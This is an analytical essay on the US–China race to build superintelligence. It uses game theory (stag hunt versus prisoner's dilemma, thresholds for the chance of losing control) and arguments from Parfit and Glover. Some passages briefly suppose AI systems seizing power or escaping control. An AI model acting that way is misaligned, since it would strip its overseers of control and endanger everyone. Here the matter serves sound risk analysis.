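| **Defensive and offensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks that in most periods of history, offensive and defensive arms have looked alike but defence has been stronger. Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous world because its leaders expected the next war to be short and to favour whoever struck first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

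AI belongs in the top row of the table. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong.

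There is less agreement about whether AI favours attack. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear it could help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. It might also make an impenetrable missile defence possible. Between nuclear powers, such a defence would count as offensive, because a country that no longer feared retaliation could strike first.

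James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, doubts that AI could make a first strike reliable. The defender can use decoys, randomize its procedures and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker can't test the plan in real conditions. His argument is strong because even a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's cities. If it holds for AI in general, AI belongs in the top right of the table, where both sides may be able to feel safe.

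But another contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would probably make such a strike possible may frighten Chinese officials whether or not it is true.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the same collection about whether speed makes a race more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, because cutting corners on safety will have more serious consequences as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's remedy also seems incomplete, because a fast and open race might show each government what the other has built but not what the other wants, which is the source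 of doubt in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

### Frightened rivals and greedy ones

According to the spiral model, fear alone can drive two states into conflict. Charles Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the security dilemma gives this model a rational foundation, since states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. According to the opposing deterrence model, wars happen because nobody has sufficiently deterred an aggressor. Reassurance is the best policy toward a frightened rival, but restraint will encourage an aggressor.

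People have long objected that some rivals really are aggressors. In 1951 a reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* thought Butterfield carried Christian charity almost to excess in his essays, because the power of bad men is never negligible. The political scientist Andrew Kydd later built a model with both "greedy" states, which want war, and "security seekers", which want peace. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their work can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that mistrust is the problem. They add that, for a believer in deterrence, an arms race may even prevent a war by making it not worth starting.

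A state that misjudges a rival can create hostility neither side intended if it is too suspicious, or leave itself open to coercion if it is too trusting. British leaders in the 1930s were well aware of the danger of too much suspicion, because many people had concluded that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War. They treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that this policy was well designed for a Germany content with its position, and that it "helped destroy Europe".

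A rival's arming does little to show whether it is frightened or greedy, since both kinds of state arm. Peaceful words are not much better evidence, as Hitler's naval agreement showed. Having more arms than a country could need for its defence seems to be stronger evidence of greed. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British Prime Minister, that Hitler was arming only to defend Germany. Chamberlain answered that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any longer, and asked what the additional weapons were for.

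Chamberlain was right about Germany, but Jervis warns that the same inference is often mistaken, because states underestimate how much they threaten others. At a naval conference in 1930, the United States refused to let Japan have 70% as many heavy cruisers as the Americans had and insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman said his people would conclude that the Americans wanted to keep open the possibility of attacking Japan.

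A rival's response to restraint is better evidence of its intentions than its response to confrontation. An insecure state, Jervis says, will reduce its arms if others conciliate it and will reply in kind if they confront it. A greedy state also arms when confronted, but it has no reason to disarm when others hold back. If the United States races and China then builds data centres as fast as it can, Washington will have learned little about Chinese intentions. It would learn more if it slowed down and saw whether China slowed too or sped up to take advantage.

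The United States could find out whether its rival would hold back only if it could survive the rival's refusal. Jervis points out that a state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to choose at the same moment as its rival, since it can wait to see what the rival does and then respond. A lead of several months might give the United States time to do that, unless a short delay could make it lose the contest for good.

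## When would each side stop if it knew the other would?

In the two arms races tabulated above, each state has only its rival to fear. In a race to superintelligence, either state could also lose control of its AI, endangering both. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares the contestants to rival cities hurrying to pull in wooden horses that may hold either treasure or enemy soldiers. If both governments think the danger is large enough, each will want to stop as long as the other does, which makes the race a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

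### How large the danger has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, contains a simple model of the choice. A side that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it gains W. The other side falls under the winner's domination and loses L. With probability q the winner loses control, and then both sides lose D. If neither builds, both score 0. (L and D stood for other quantities in the earlier calculation about the lesser evil.)

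Suppose a government knows that its rival will hold back. If it holds back too, it scores 0. If it builds, it can expect

(1 − q) × W − q × D.

This is less than 0, so holding back is better, when

q > W ÷ (W + D).

If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on L, because a government can't lose to a rival that stops. So fear of defeat, however great, gives a government no reason to race against a rival it knows will stop.

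If the rival races, however, a state with an even chance of winning scores (1 − q) × (W + L) ÷ 2 higher by joining the race than by holding back. With q = 20%, W = L = 1 and D = 9, a state's scores are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0 | −2.6 |
| **State races** | −1.0 | −1.8 |

This is a stag hunt. If q were only 5%, a state that raced alone could expect to gain 0.5, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

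### How much trust restraint needs

A government rarely knows what its rival will do, so it also matters how likely it thinks restraint is. In the table, holding back is better by 1.0 if the rival holds back, and racing is better by 0.8 if the rival races. If t is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should hold back when

t × 1.0 > (1 − t) × 0.8,

which means that t must be above 0.44. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, so that L is 3, the advantage of racing against a racer doubles to 1.6 and t must be above 0.62. Fear of losing leaves mutual restraint possible but makes it harder to reach.

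The trust that a state needs also depends heavily on q. These figures keep W at 1 and D at 9.

| Chance of losing control | Trust needed if L = 1 | Trust needed if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

Just above the threshold, a state would have to be nearly certain that its rival would stop. This weakens one conclusion of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that cooperation with China should be possible given the AI companies' own leaders' estimates of the danger. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the danger at 10% or more. If D is nine times W, then at 10% or slightly above, an agreement is barely stable and any suspicion could undo it.

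*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of a government that builds superintelligence even though it takes the danger seriously. The government thinks that if it builds, it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, and that Chinese domination would be as bad as loss of control. So it builds, because that seems the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

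### If the rival will not stop

Tan (2025) gives the most serious reply to these calculations in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which studies a race that is already under way. Suppose that the prize for deploying superintelligence first is worth 10, deploying lowers a side's payoff by 1, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that lowers each side's payoff by 100. The side that deploys first can expect 5 − 50 − 1 = −46. The side that waits while its rival deploys can expect −50. Deploying is better by 4, and would still be better by 4 if the catastrophe were ten times as bad, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way.

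Tan calls the conditions under which this happens a "suicide region", since both sides rush to deploy something each expects to lose from. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because states deploy under the same conditions as before but more of those deployments are expected to do net harm. In a version of the argument for policymakers, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing are already in this region.

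The same cancellation occurs in the right-hand column of the LessWrong post's game, where D has no effect on the advantage of racing when the rival races. An opponent of racing should grant Tan that if the rival is certain to race and would be exactly as likely to lose control, the size of the shared danger is no reason to stay out.

But the cancellation depends on someone deploying in any case. With Tan's payoffs, a side that deployed against a rival willing to wait would get −46 instead of 0. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In this example, though, neither side would want to break a pause that it expected the other to keep. The pause would fail if one side expected the other to break it.

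### A bigger prize may bring a bigger danger

Defenders of racing might answer that the prize is large enough to put even a 20% danger below the threshold. Doubling W from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 10% to about 18%. Katzke and Futerman argue that W and q can't be set separately. To give its builder a decisive military advantage, superintelligence would have to defeat every other army and every other advanced AI. Its abilities would probably have to improve extremely fast to do that, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. An AI that could defeat every army would also be the worst kind to lose control of.

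Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that a winner might face even if it kept control, both of which make racing alone less attractive. A rival that expected permanent subjection might attack the winner's data centres before the project was finished. The second is the danger to American democracy that Mateusz also described.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a stag hunt. In their example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and its rival scores 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. But the numbers are only illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that anyone who assumes an enormous prize should also assume a larger danger, but not that the danger is above the threshold.

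The prize may also be smaller than advocates of racing think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If W and L are both halved, the threshold falls from 10% to about 5%, and the trust needed when q is 20% falls from 44% to 22%.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A government can also hold back by building more slowly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, assumes that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm of size c.

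Let A be the value of being first, B the value of being second, x the chance that a country keeping to the normal pace beats one that accelerates, and c the expected harm to each country if either or both accelerate. A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) from its better chance of being first. If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a stag hunt, and both countries can settle on the normal pace. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a stag hunt when c is above 2. If c is 4, a country should keep to the normal pace when it sees at least a 50% chance that its rival will.

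Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from less advanced AI until it does. Suppose the benefit to a country of accelerating exceeds the harm from the danger by 1 unit. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the country will still keep to the normal pace if doing so earns it just over 0.11 units more per round. If the chance is 50%, it must earn over 1 unit more per round. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both sides think AGI is close. It is also unclear why the slower country would earn more in the meantime, since companies with more capable models usually have more to sell.

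### Leaders and laggards

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team can finish sooner by neglecting safety, and the winner's precautions alone determine the chance of disaster. Suppose skill and corner-cutting matter equally in a race between two teams, and each team thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams know each other's abilities exactly, it is 67%, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. But if the two teams know neither ability and think a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, they take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

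In that model, the harm from a disaster never exceeds the benefit of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the harm to be much greater than the benefit. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. They assume that a state that pauses has no such risk. They find four possible outcomes. In "Preemption" both sides race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. In "Trust" each side would pause if it were sure the other would too. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

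The outcome depends on how bad loss of control would be and how far ahead the leader is. The figures below apply their formulas to a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. The harm from losing control is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

| Cost of losing control | Evenly matched rivals | A leader with a 90% chance of winning on equal terms |
|---|---|---|
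| Below 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Depends on trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Suppose the cost is 3. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing. It accepts the 15% danger because it would otherwise almost certainly lose. The leader's chance of winning falls to 67%, but it still prefers to pause because racing would put its probable victory at risk. At a cost of 4, the laggard also prefers to pause.

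The United States is in something like the leader's position, but the result supports a slower and more careful American programme better than it supports a unilateral halt. A leader that "pauses" in these formulas still wins two times in three, so it must still be building, slowly and with perfect safety.

This difference also affects which side is harder to restrain. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a state that holds back has no chance of winning. If the leader would win 80% of races, q is 20%, L is 1 and D is 9, the leader needs 56% trust to hold back. The laggard needs only 24%, because it would be giving up a race it would probably have lost. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is more tempted to race, because the leader may win even while it pauses. The leader would therefore need more reassurance under an agreement to halt, and the laggard under an agreement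 to go slowly.

More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive. When Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty doubles, evenly matched rivals can agree to pause once the cost of losing control is about 0.8, compared with 1.6 in the table. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes as signs that people now think loss of control would cost more. These mostly reflect the views of Western researchers and voters. KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI summarises the paper in *The Selfish Moratorium*, which leaves whether states now meet the conditions for a pause as "a separate question".

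### When the two sides judge the danger differently

Suppose the two governments no longer share an estimate of q. One puts it at 20% and the other at 5%, while both still set W and L at 1 and D at 9. The less worried government expects to gain 0.5 by racing alone, so it will race whatever its rival does. The more worried government knows this and races too, though it expects −1.8. Even the less worried government would be better off if both stopped, since it expects −0.45 from a race. But it won't keep an agreement to stop unless the penalty for breaking it is more than 0.5. Both estimates of q have to be above the threshold, so persuading only the more cautious government achieves little.

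Doubt about the other side's estimate can be enough to start a race. If a government needs 44% trust before it will stop, and thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival puts q below 10%, its trust can't exceed 40%. It should then race, even though the rival may be just as worried as it is. Baliga and Sjöström described doubt spreading in the same way, but about the cost of arms rather than opinions about AI risk.

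The governments may also agree that superintelligence is dangerous while each believes it would be the more careful builder. Tan calls the extra incentive this creates to go first a "saviour premium". Suppose each side thinks it would have a 20% chance of losing control and its rival would have a 40% chance. Neither would race against a rival that was sure to stop, but how confident each must be that the other will stop rises from 44% to 62%, the same increase as when losing became three times as bad.

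Warnings about the danger also do less good when each side thinks itself the safer builder. If D rises from 9 to 99, two governments that agree on a 20% danger need only 4% trust instead of 44%. Two governments that each think themselves safer still need 36%, because the worse a catastrophe would be, the more each wants to keep the technology out of the other's hands. Two governments that both fear AI can therefore keep racing because each trusts itself to build it more safely.

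All of this assumes that people respond to the size of the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with 338 participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, paired players chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that moved them 50% further and paid more. Unsafe steps raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe step about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and there was some evidence that falling behind also made them more likely to choose it.

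The setback in this experiment fell only on the player who took the risk, so it isn't a test of shared danger. The findings about opponents and falling behind also come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. Still, the experiment is some evidence that people in a race respond more to their rival than to the odds. Players who copy each other can sustain mutual restraint as well as a race, but raising the estimate of q may change their behaviour less than the thresholds imply.

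### Whether a second racer adds danger

In both the LessWrong post's game and the RAND model, two racers are no more dangerous than one. This assumption favours racing, because it means that a state joining a race already under way adds nothing to the risk. Abraham and colleagues list it among the assumptions that might change their results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing substantially increases the danger, partly because it gives safety research less chance to work.

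Suppose one racer alone has a 20% chance of losing control, and a second raises that chance above 29%. If W and L are 1 and D is 9, a state should hold back even if its rival is certain to race, because accepting the 20% risk and probably losing is better than competing and making disaster more likely. If L is 3, the risk with two racers has to reach 40% before holding back alone is better.

The danger might rise this much if the loser's AI could also escape control. If each of two AIs had an independent 20% chance of escaping, the combined danger would be 36%. At that level, a state should stop alone if L is 1. If L is 3, it still shouldn't stop alone, but the trust needed falls from 62% to 24%. Tan's cancellation no longer holds in either case, because a state that stays out of the race reduces the danger to itself. How much danger a second racer adds is therefore about as important as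 q, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

### Who is weighing the danger

A government is also made up of people with different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues note that American leaders face a presidential election every four years and may favour policies that bring results sooner. A company's chief executive may have different stakes. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that for somebody who would otherwise age and die, getting superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less for ever. For them, winning might be as good as losing control is bad, which would put the threshold at 50%.

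If q is 20%, a government with a threshold of 10% would want mutual restraint, while an executive with a threshold of 50% would want to race even if the rival had stopped. Two governments in a stag hunt could then agree to stop only if each could also restrain its own companies.

### Too little danger, or too easy to cheat

Some defenders of racing accept the logic but dispute the probabilities. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who says deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash argues that countries can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI is the same act as firing it. A country that had kept its promise not to build AGI would have nothing to retaliate with.

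The figure of 50% is right only for someone who thinks losing control would be no worse than winning would be good, and a government that counts its own citizens' deaths is unlikely to think that. But a lower estimate of the danger is a reasonable ground for disagreement. Someone who puts q at 1% and D at nine times W expects to gain 0.9W by racing alone, and is right to call the game a prisoner's dilemma. Arguments about the structure of the game won't change that person's mind, so an opponent has to produce evidence about the danger.

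Ash also worries that a rival could build in secret. Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement would be extremely unstable because "breakout", where one side suddenly races ahead to superintelligence, is too easy. But secrecy doesn't change the threshold. If q is 20% and D is 9, a government that cheats against a compliant rival expects to lose 1.0 even if nobody finds out, so a government that agrees about the danger has no reason to cheat. Its rival can't see what it believes, though, and if cheating is easy to hide, good behaviour so far is little reassurance.

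Katzke and Futerman think a secret project on this scale is unlikely to succeed because other countries could watch its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers. The Soviet Union obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project. They also expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, but Vaynman and Volpe think military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. A new data centre is hard to hide, but a company that already owns large ones might begin a forbidden project without building anything a satellite could see.

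## Does the argument defeat itself when both sides act on it?

Critics often call the racing argument self-defeating, which can mean several things. Two governments that follow the argument might each end up worse off by their own standards. A government that races because it expects its rival to race might bring about the race it expected. And if two governments think alike, one's decision to race may be a sign that the other will race too.

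### When everyone follows the same principle

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone in a group succeeds in following it, each person is certain to achieve the aims it sets less well than if nobody had followed it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, explains that self-defeat is direct when it comes from doing what the theory recommends, and indirect when it comes from trying to follow the theory or being disposed to.

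The prisoner's dilemma is an example of direct self-defeat. The police question two prisoners separately. Confessing saves each of them two years in prison whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves ten years instead of the two they would serve if both stayed silent.

Parfit does not think that such cases refute a theory of self-interest. He imagines altruists telling a self-interested group that altruists do better even in self-interested terms. The group can answer that each altruist still does worse than he could have done for himself, and is only lucky to be among other altruists. A theory of self-interest is advice to individuals, and each individual who follows it gains. If two governments rank the outcomes by their own interests, the racing argument survives the charge of self-defeat in the same way. Both may regret the race, but each may still be right that joining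 it was its best move.

Parfit holds morality to a stricter standard. Most people believe that they have special duties to their own children, patients or fellow citizens. Parfit imagines two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger and cannot communicate. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Two children live if both strangers save their own, and six live, three from each family, if both save the other's. Parfit argues that, on most views, morality is an answer to the question of how we should all act, and that an answer that leaves everyone's children worse off can't be right. He therefore thinks we should revise ordinary morality for such cases.

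Parfit grants that loving parents may be unable to let their own child die, and thinks it better on the whole that they stay loving. But he says governments ought to be able to stop favouring their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country. If mutual restraint would be better for both Americans and Chinese, his objection applies to a US president who defends racing as a duty to Americans while a Chinese leader defends it as a duty to the Chinese.

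The objection does not require either government to stop alone. According to Parfit, if the two parents could communicate, ordinary morality would already require them to make a joint promise, with each bound only if the other promises too. His argument therefore counts against two governments that could make such a promise but don't, and much less against a government whose rival has refused.

### What the two sides are trying to achieve

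Two governments might instead share an aim, such as minimizing the chance of catastrophe for everyone. Parfit shows that a theory that gives everyone the same aim can't be directly self-defeating. If people's acts together produce the best possible result, nobody could have improved it by acting differently, so everyone has followed the theory.

But people with a shared aim can still end up with a worse result than they could reach together. In one of Parfit's examples, two people have made choices that together produce the third-best result, and neither can improve on it by changing course alone. Two racing governments would be in this position if an unopposed winner would be more dangerous for the world than two competitors, and no racers would be safest. They could then keep racing even though stopping together would better serve their shared aim.

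More often, each government believes that the world would be worse off if the other won. At least one of them must be wrong, and that government fails to follow the lesser-evil principle even though it is trying to. The self-defeat is then indirect, and Parfit argues that indirect self-defeat does not show a theory to be false. It can show that people would do better with different habits for making decisions. The principle that the safer side may race could be true and still be a bad guide for governments.

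The case that the argument is self-defeating is weaker if a government's only aim is to avoid being ruled by its rival. Suppose that two evenly matched countries will both build superintelligence, and that rushing brings a 20% chance of losing control of it. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of ending up under the other's rule. If both rush, that chance falls to 40%, because 20% of the time neither country wins, so racing does no harm by this standard. But few people have only this aim, since they also want to stay alive. And if mutual restraint meant that nobody built superintelligence, racing would be worse even by this standard, because restraint would have left neither country under the other's rule.

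### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further than Parfit and deny that racing serves even the likely winner. They start from a prisoner's dilemma that a defender of racing would accept, then revise the scores in three steps. The table gives one country's score for each outcome.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
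| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **After counting the risks of a race** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **After doubting the prize** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **After counting the gains from cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision rests on there being several ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. AI systems might seize power, or people might use obedient systems to seize it. A rival might start a war to avoid being subjugated. A series of smaller shocks might break down institutions, or people might gradually hand over decisions to machines until they could no longer take them back. If these five dangers were independent and each had only a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%. Technical work that makes AI do what its developers intend removes only the danger that AI systems seize power. Reducing the others also requires laws, treaties and public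 debate, which are slow.

Racing also weakens technical safety work. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Many safety tests are useful only if somebody will stop when a system fails them, and developers who are racing are reluctant to do that.

It is doubtful that winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals, because a small lead may not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need AI at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15, rather than at level 29. Leads that large are hard to keep when a rival can steal a finished model, copy it by training on its outputs, or sabotage the data centre.

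Only the last revision gives a country something to gain from restraint. After the second, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back (3 against 3), and better if its rival races (1 against 0), though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is no longer the dominant strategy at that point. In the last revision, they raise the score for mutual restraint to 5, on the ground that countries could cooperate on safety and reduce the risk of war. The game then becomes a stag hunt, and a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. That figure is only an illustration, because they warn that only the order of the scores matters. They also suggest that the table may be too favorable to racing, since human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

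Their conclusion is therefore narrower than the claim that racing is in nobody's interest. It depends on cooperation being possible, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

A rival might also attack the project before it succeeds, as Katzke and Futerman warn. The rival might hold back for three reasons, but each weakens the case for racing. The rival might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then it would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but then the contest is close and the racer may well lose. This objection to racing is strong against a government that races for security, because that government already believes superintelligence would let one state overpower all others. It is weaker against one that thinks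 a rival would not dare to attack a nuclear power.

### A danger of one's own making

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that neither side's choice affects the other's. Parfit doubted that this was true of the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each could see much of what the other built and deployed, and each faced similar decisions repeatedly, so restraint by one side might have led to restraint by the other. If the two sides' choices do affect each other, a side that forecasts its rival will race is partly forecasting its own behaviour.

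Besides rivals that would race regardless and rivals that would race only in response, there may be some that would race against a hesitant opponent but give up against a determined one. Racing would deter these rivals. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China will race regardless, a 60% chance that it will race only if the United States does, and a 10% chance that it will not race at all. The official should then put the chance of China racing at 90% if the United States races and 30% if it holds back.

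Seeing China race after the United States did gives the official little reason to feel vindicated. It raises the chance that China would have raced anyway only from 30% to 33% (30 ÷ 90), because once the United States had begun, China would very probably have raced whether or not it would have done so otherwise.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect that a rival will often race in response. A country that races may convince its rival that only racing can prevent domination, and may wrongly convince it that mutual restraint was never possible. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes the same circle among companies. In its example, a company called OpenMind mistreats digital copies of human brains and says its competitors leave it no choice. If every company acted on that excuse, together they would create the competition it depends on, and the excuse would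 lose its basis if they all ignored it. The paper adds that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden not to intensify the race. The same seems true of the United States, since the leader's decisions do the most to set the pace others think they must match.

The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* grants that the United States would probably beat a China that wasn't racing, but says that China might then respond to American AGI by declaring an emergency and building its own within a year or two. The essay compares this to the Manhattan Project, which continued after it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. The American bomb then gave other countries, above all the Soviet Union, a reason to want one. A country that wins the race but won't use its lead to stop the others may gain a year or two of advantage while creating the rival it feared.

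By then, however, the rival really would be racing. An official who said "China is racing" might have been wrong in the first year and right in the third. It is less clear whether a government can justify racing by citing a danger it helped create.

Criminal law limits self-defence claims by people who provoke the attacks they fight off. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, a person who provokes an attack in order to kill or seriously injure the attacker can't justify deadly force as self-defence. In many American states, a person who starts a fight loses the right of self-defence, but regains it if they clearly break off the fight and the other person keeps attacking. A person whose innocent behaviour enrages someone keeps the right.

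Few governments would start an AI race to have an excuse for winning it, so the rule about deliberate provocation seldom applies. The rule about breaking off the fight is more useful. It suggests that a government that helped start a race should visibly slow down and give its rival a chance to do the same before claiming that the rival leaves it no choice.

The legal scholar Paul Robinson proposed in 1985 that courts judge the provocation and the defence separately. A person in real danger may defend himself, but he must still answer for causing the danger, according to what he intended or foresaw when he caused it. On this view, a government could be justified in continuing a race it was wrong to begin. Its earlier wrong would not oblige it to accept defeat, though it might oblige it to do more than its rival to end the race.

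It also matters whether the rival's response is itself justified. Kimberly Ferzan, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes people who start an attack from people who merely provoke one, for example with an insult. Only starting an attack entitles the other person to fight back. If an American project threatened to disable China's nuclear deterrent, a Chinese race might be a reasonable defence, and Washington could hardly cite it as an aggression that justified racing harder. If the United States had only published boastful plans, China's leaders would bear more of the responsibility for their decision to race. But in a fight between two people the defender's force mostly falls on the attacker, while the danger from a race falls on everybody, so a right to self-defence would justify less in a race.

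### "If we don't, someone else will"

If the rival really would race regardless, refusing to race may seem pointless. People have used this reasoning to excuse many kinds of harmful work. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, defended arms sales by saying that if Britain did not supply the arms, someone else would (quoted in *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, on the website Butterflies and Wheels).

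In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, a Polish translation of a 1975 essay, Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, truthfully, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber overseer could give the same excuse, since someone else is always willing to do the work. Most people reject the excuse in those cases, but he thinks it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it.

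Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not help much, because an accurate description of what the scientist does includes the fact that an equally skilled person is waiting to take the job. If every scientist in that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if this one did. People can get a different answer by leaving out how others will behave, but Glover warns that leaving it out can be disastrous. A state in a balance of terror might conclude that it should disarm, and be annihilated because no other state did.

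Glover prefers to look at all the other effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses can do more useful research, and may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues. A scientist who takes the job and then campaigns against such jobs will look like a hypocrite. Even taking the job in order to do it slowly has a drawback, because people who keep up a pretence for years find it hard to confine the dishonesty to one part of their lives. Some of these effects grow, because each person who refuses makes it easier for others to refuse. Glover calls these spirals, and admits that nobody can say exactly where they start.

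Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family to feed may, on balance, be right to take the job. He contrasts this scientist with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal would have had far more influence. The country or company that leads the world in AI is much more like Russell, because its withdrawal would change what others believed about the danger, as well as how fast the technology advanced.

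A company may also excuse itself by saying that it adds very little to the danger. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers again go hungry, but each bandit can now say that he did nobody any noticeable harm. Glover thinks each is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, if ten AI companies each shortened the time left for safety research by one month, each would be responsible for a tenth of the ten months lost.

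A government that races because its rival would be worse claims more than the weapons scientist, who says only that refusing would make no difference. Glover's method doesn't rule out the government's claim, but it requires the government to take the spirals into account as well as the direct effect of winning the race.

Some people would refuse to take part even if refusing made the outcome worse overall. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Alexander disputes a similar view, that careful AI companies must stop regardless of what the others do. Glover admires people who live by the principle but rejects it, because other people may suffer as a result of their refusal. His objection applies only if racing would make the outcome better.

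### A rival that thinks as we do

The two sides' choices may be linked even if neither affects the other. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that two perfectly rational players of a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate. Since they face the same problem and reason equally well, they will reach the same answer. Either both will cooperate or both will defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

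The argument is most persuasive when someone plays against an exact copy of themselves. Suppose a machine duplicates you, puts the duplicate in an identical room and offers you both the same choice between cooperating and defecting. Your copy will reason as you do, so you can be almost certain that it will choose what you choose.

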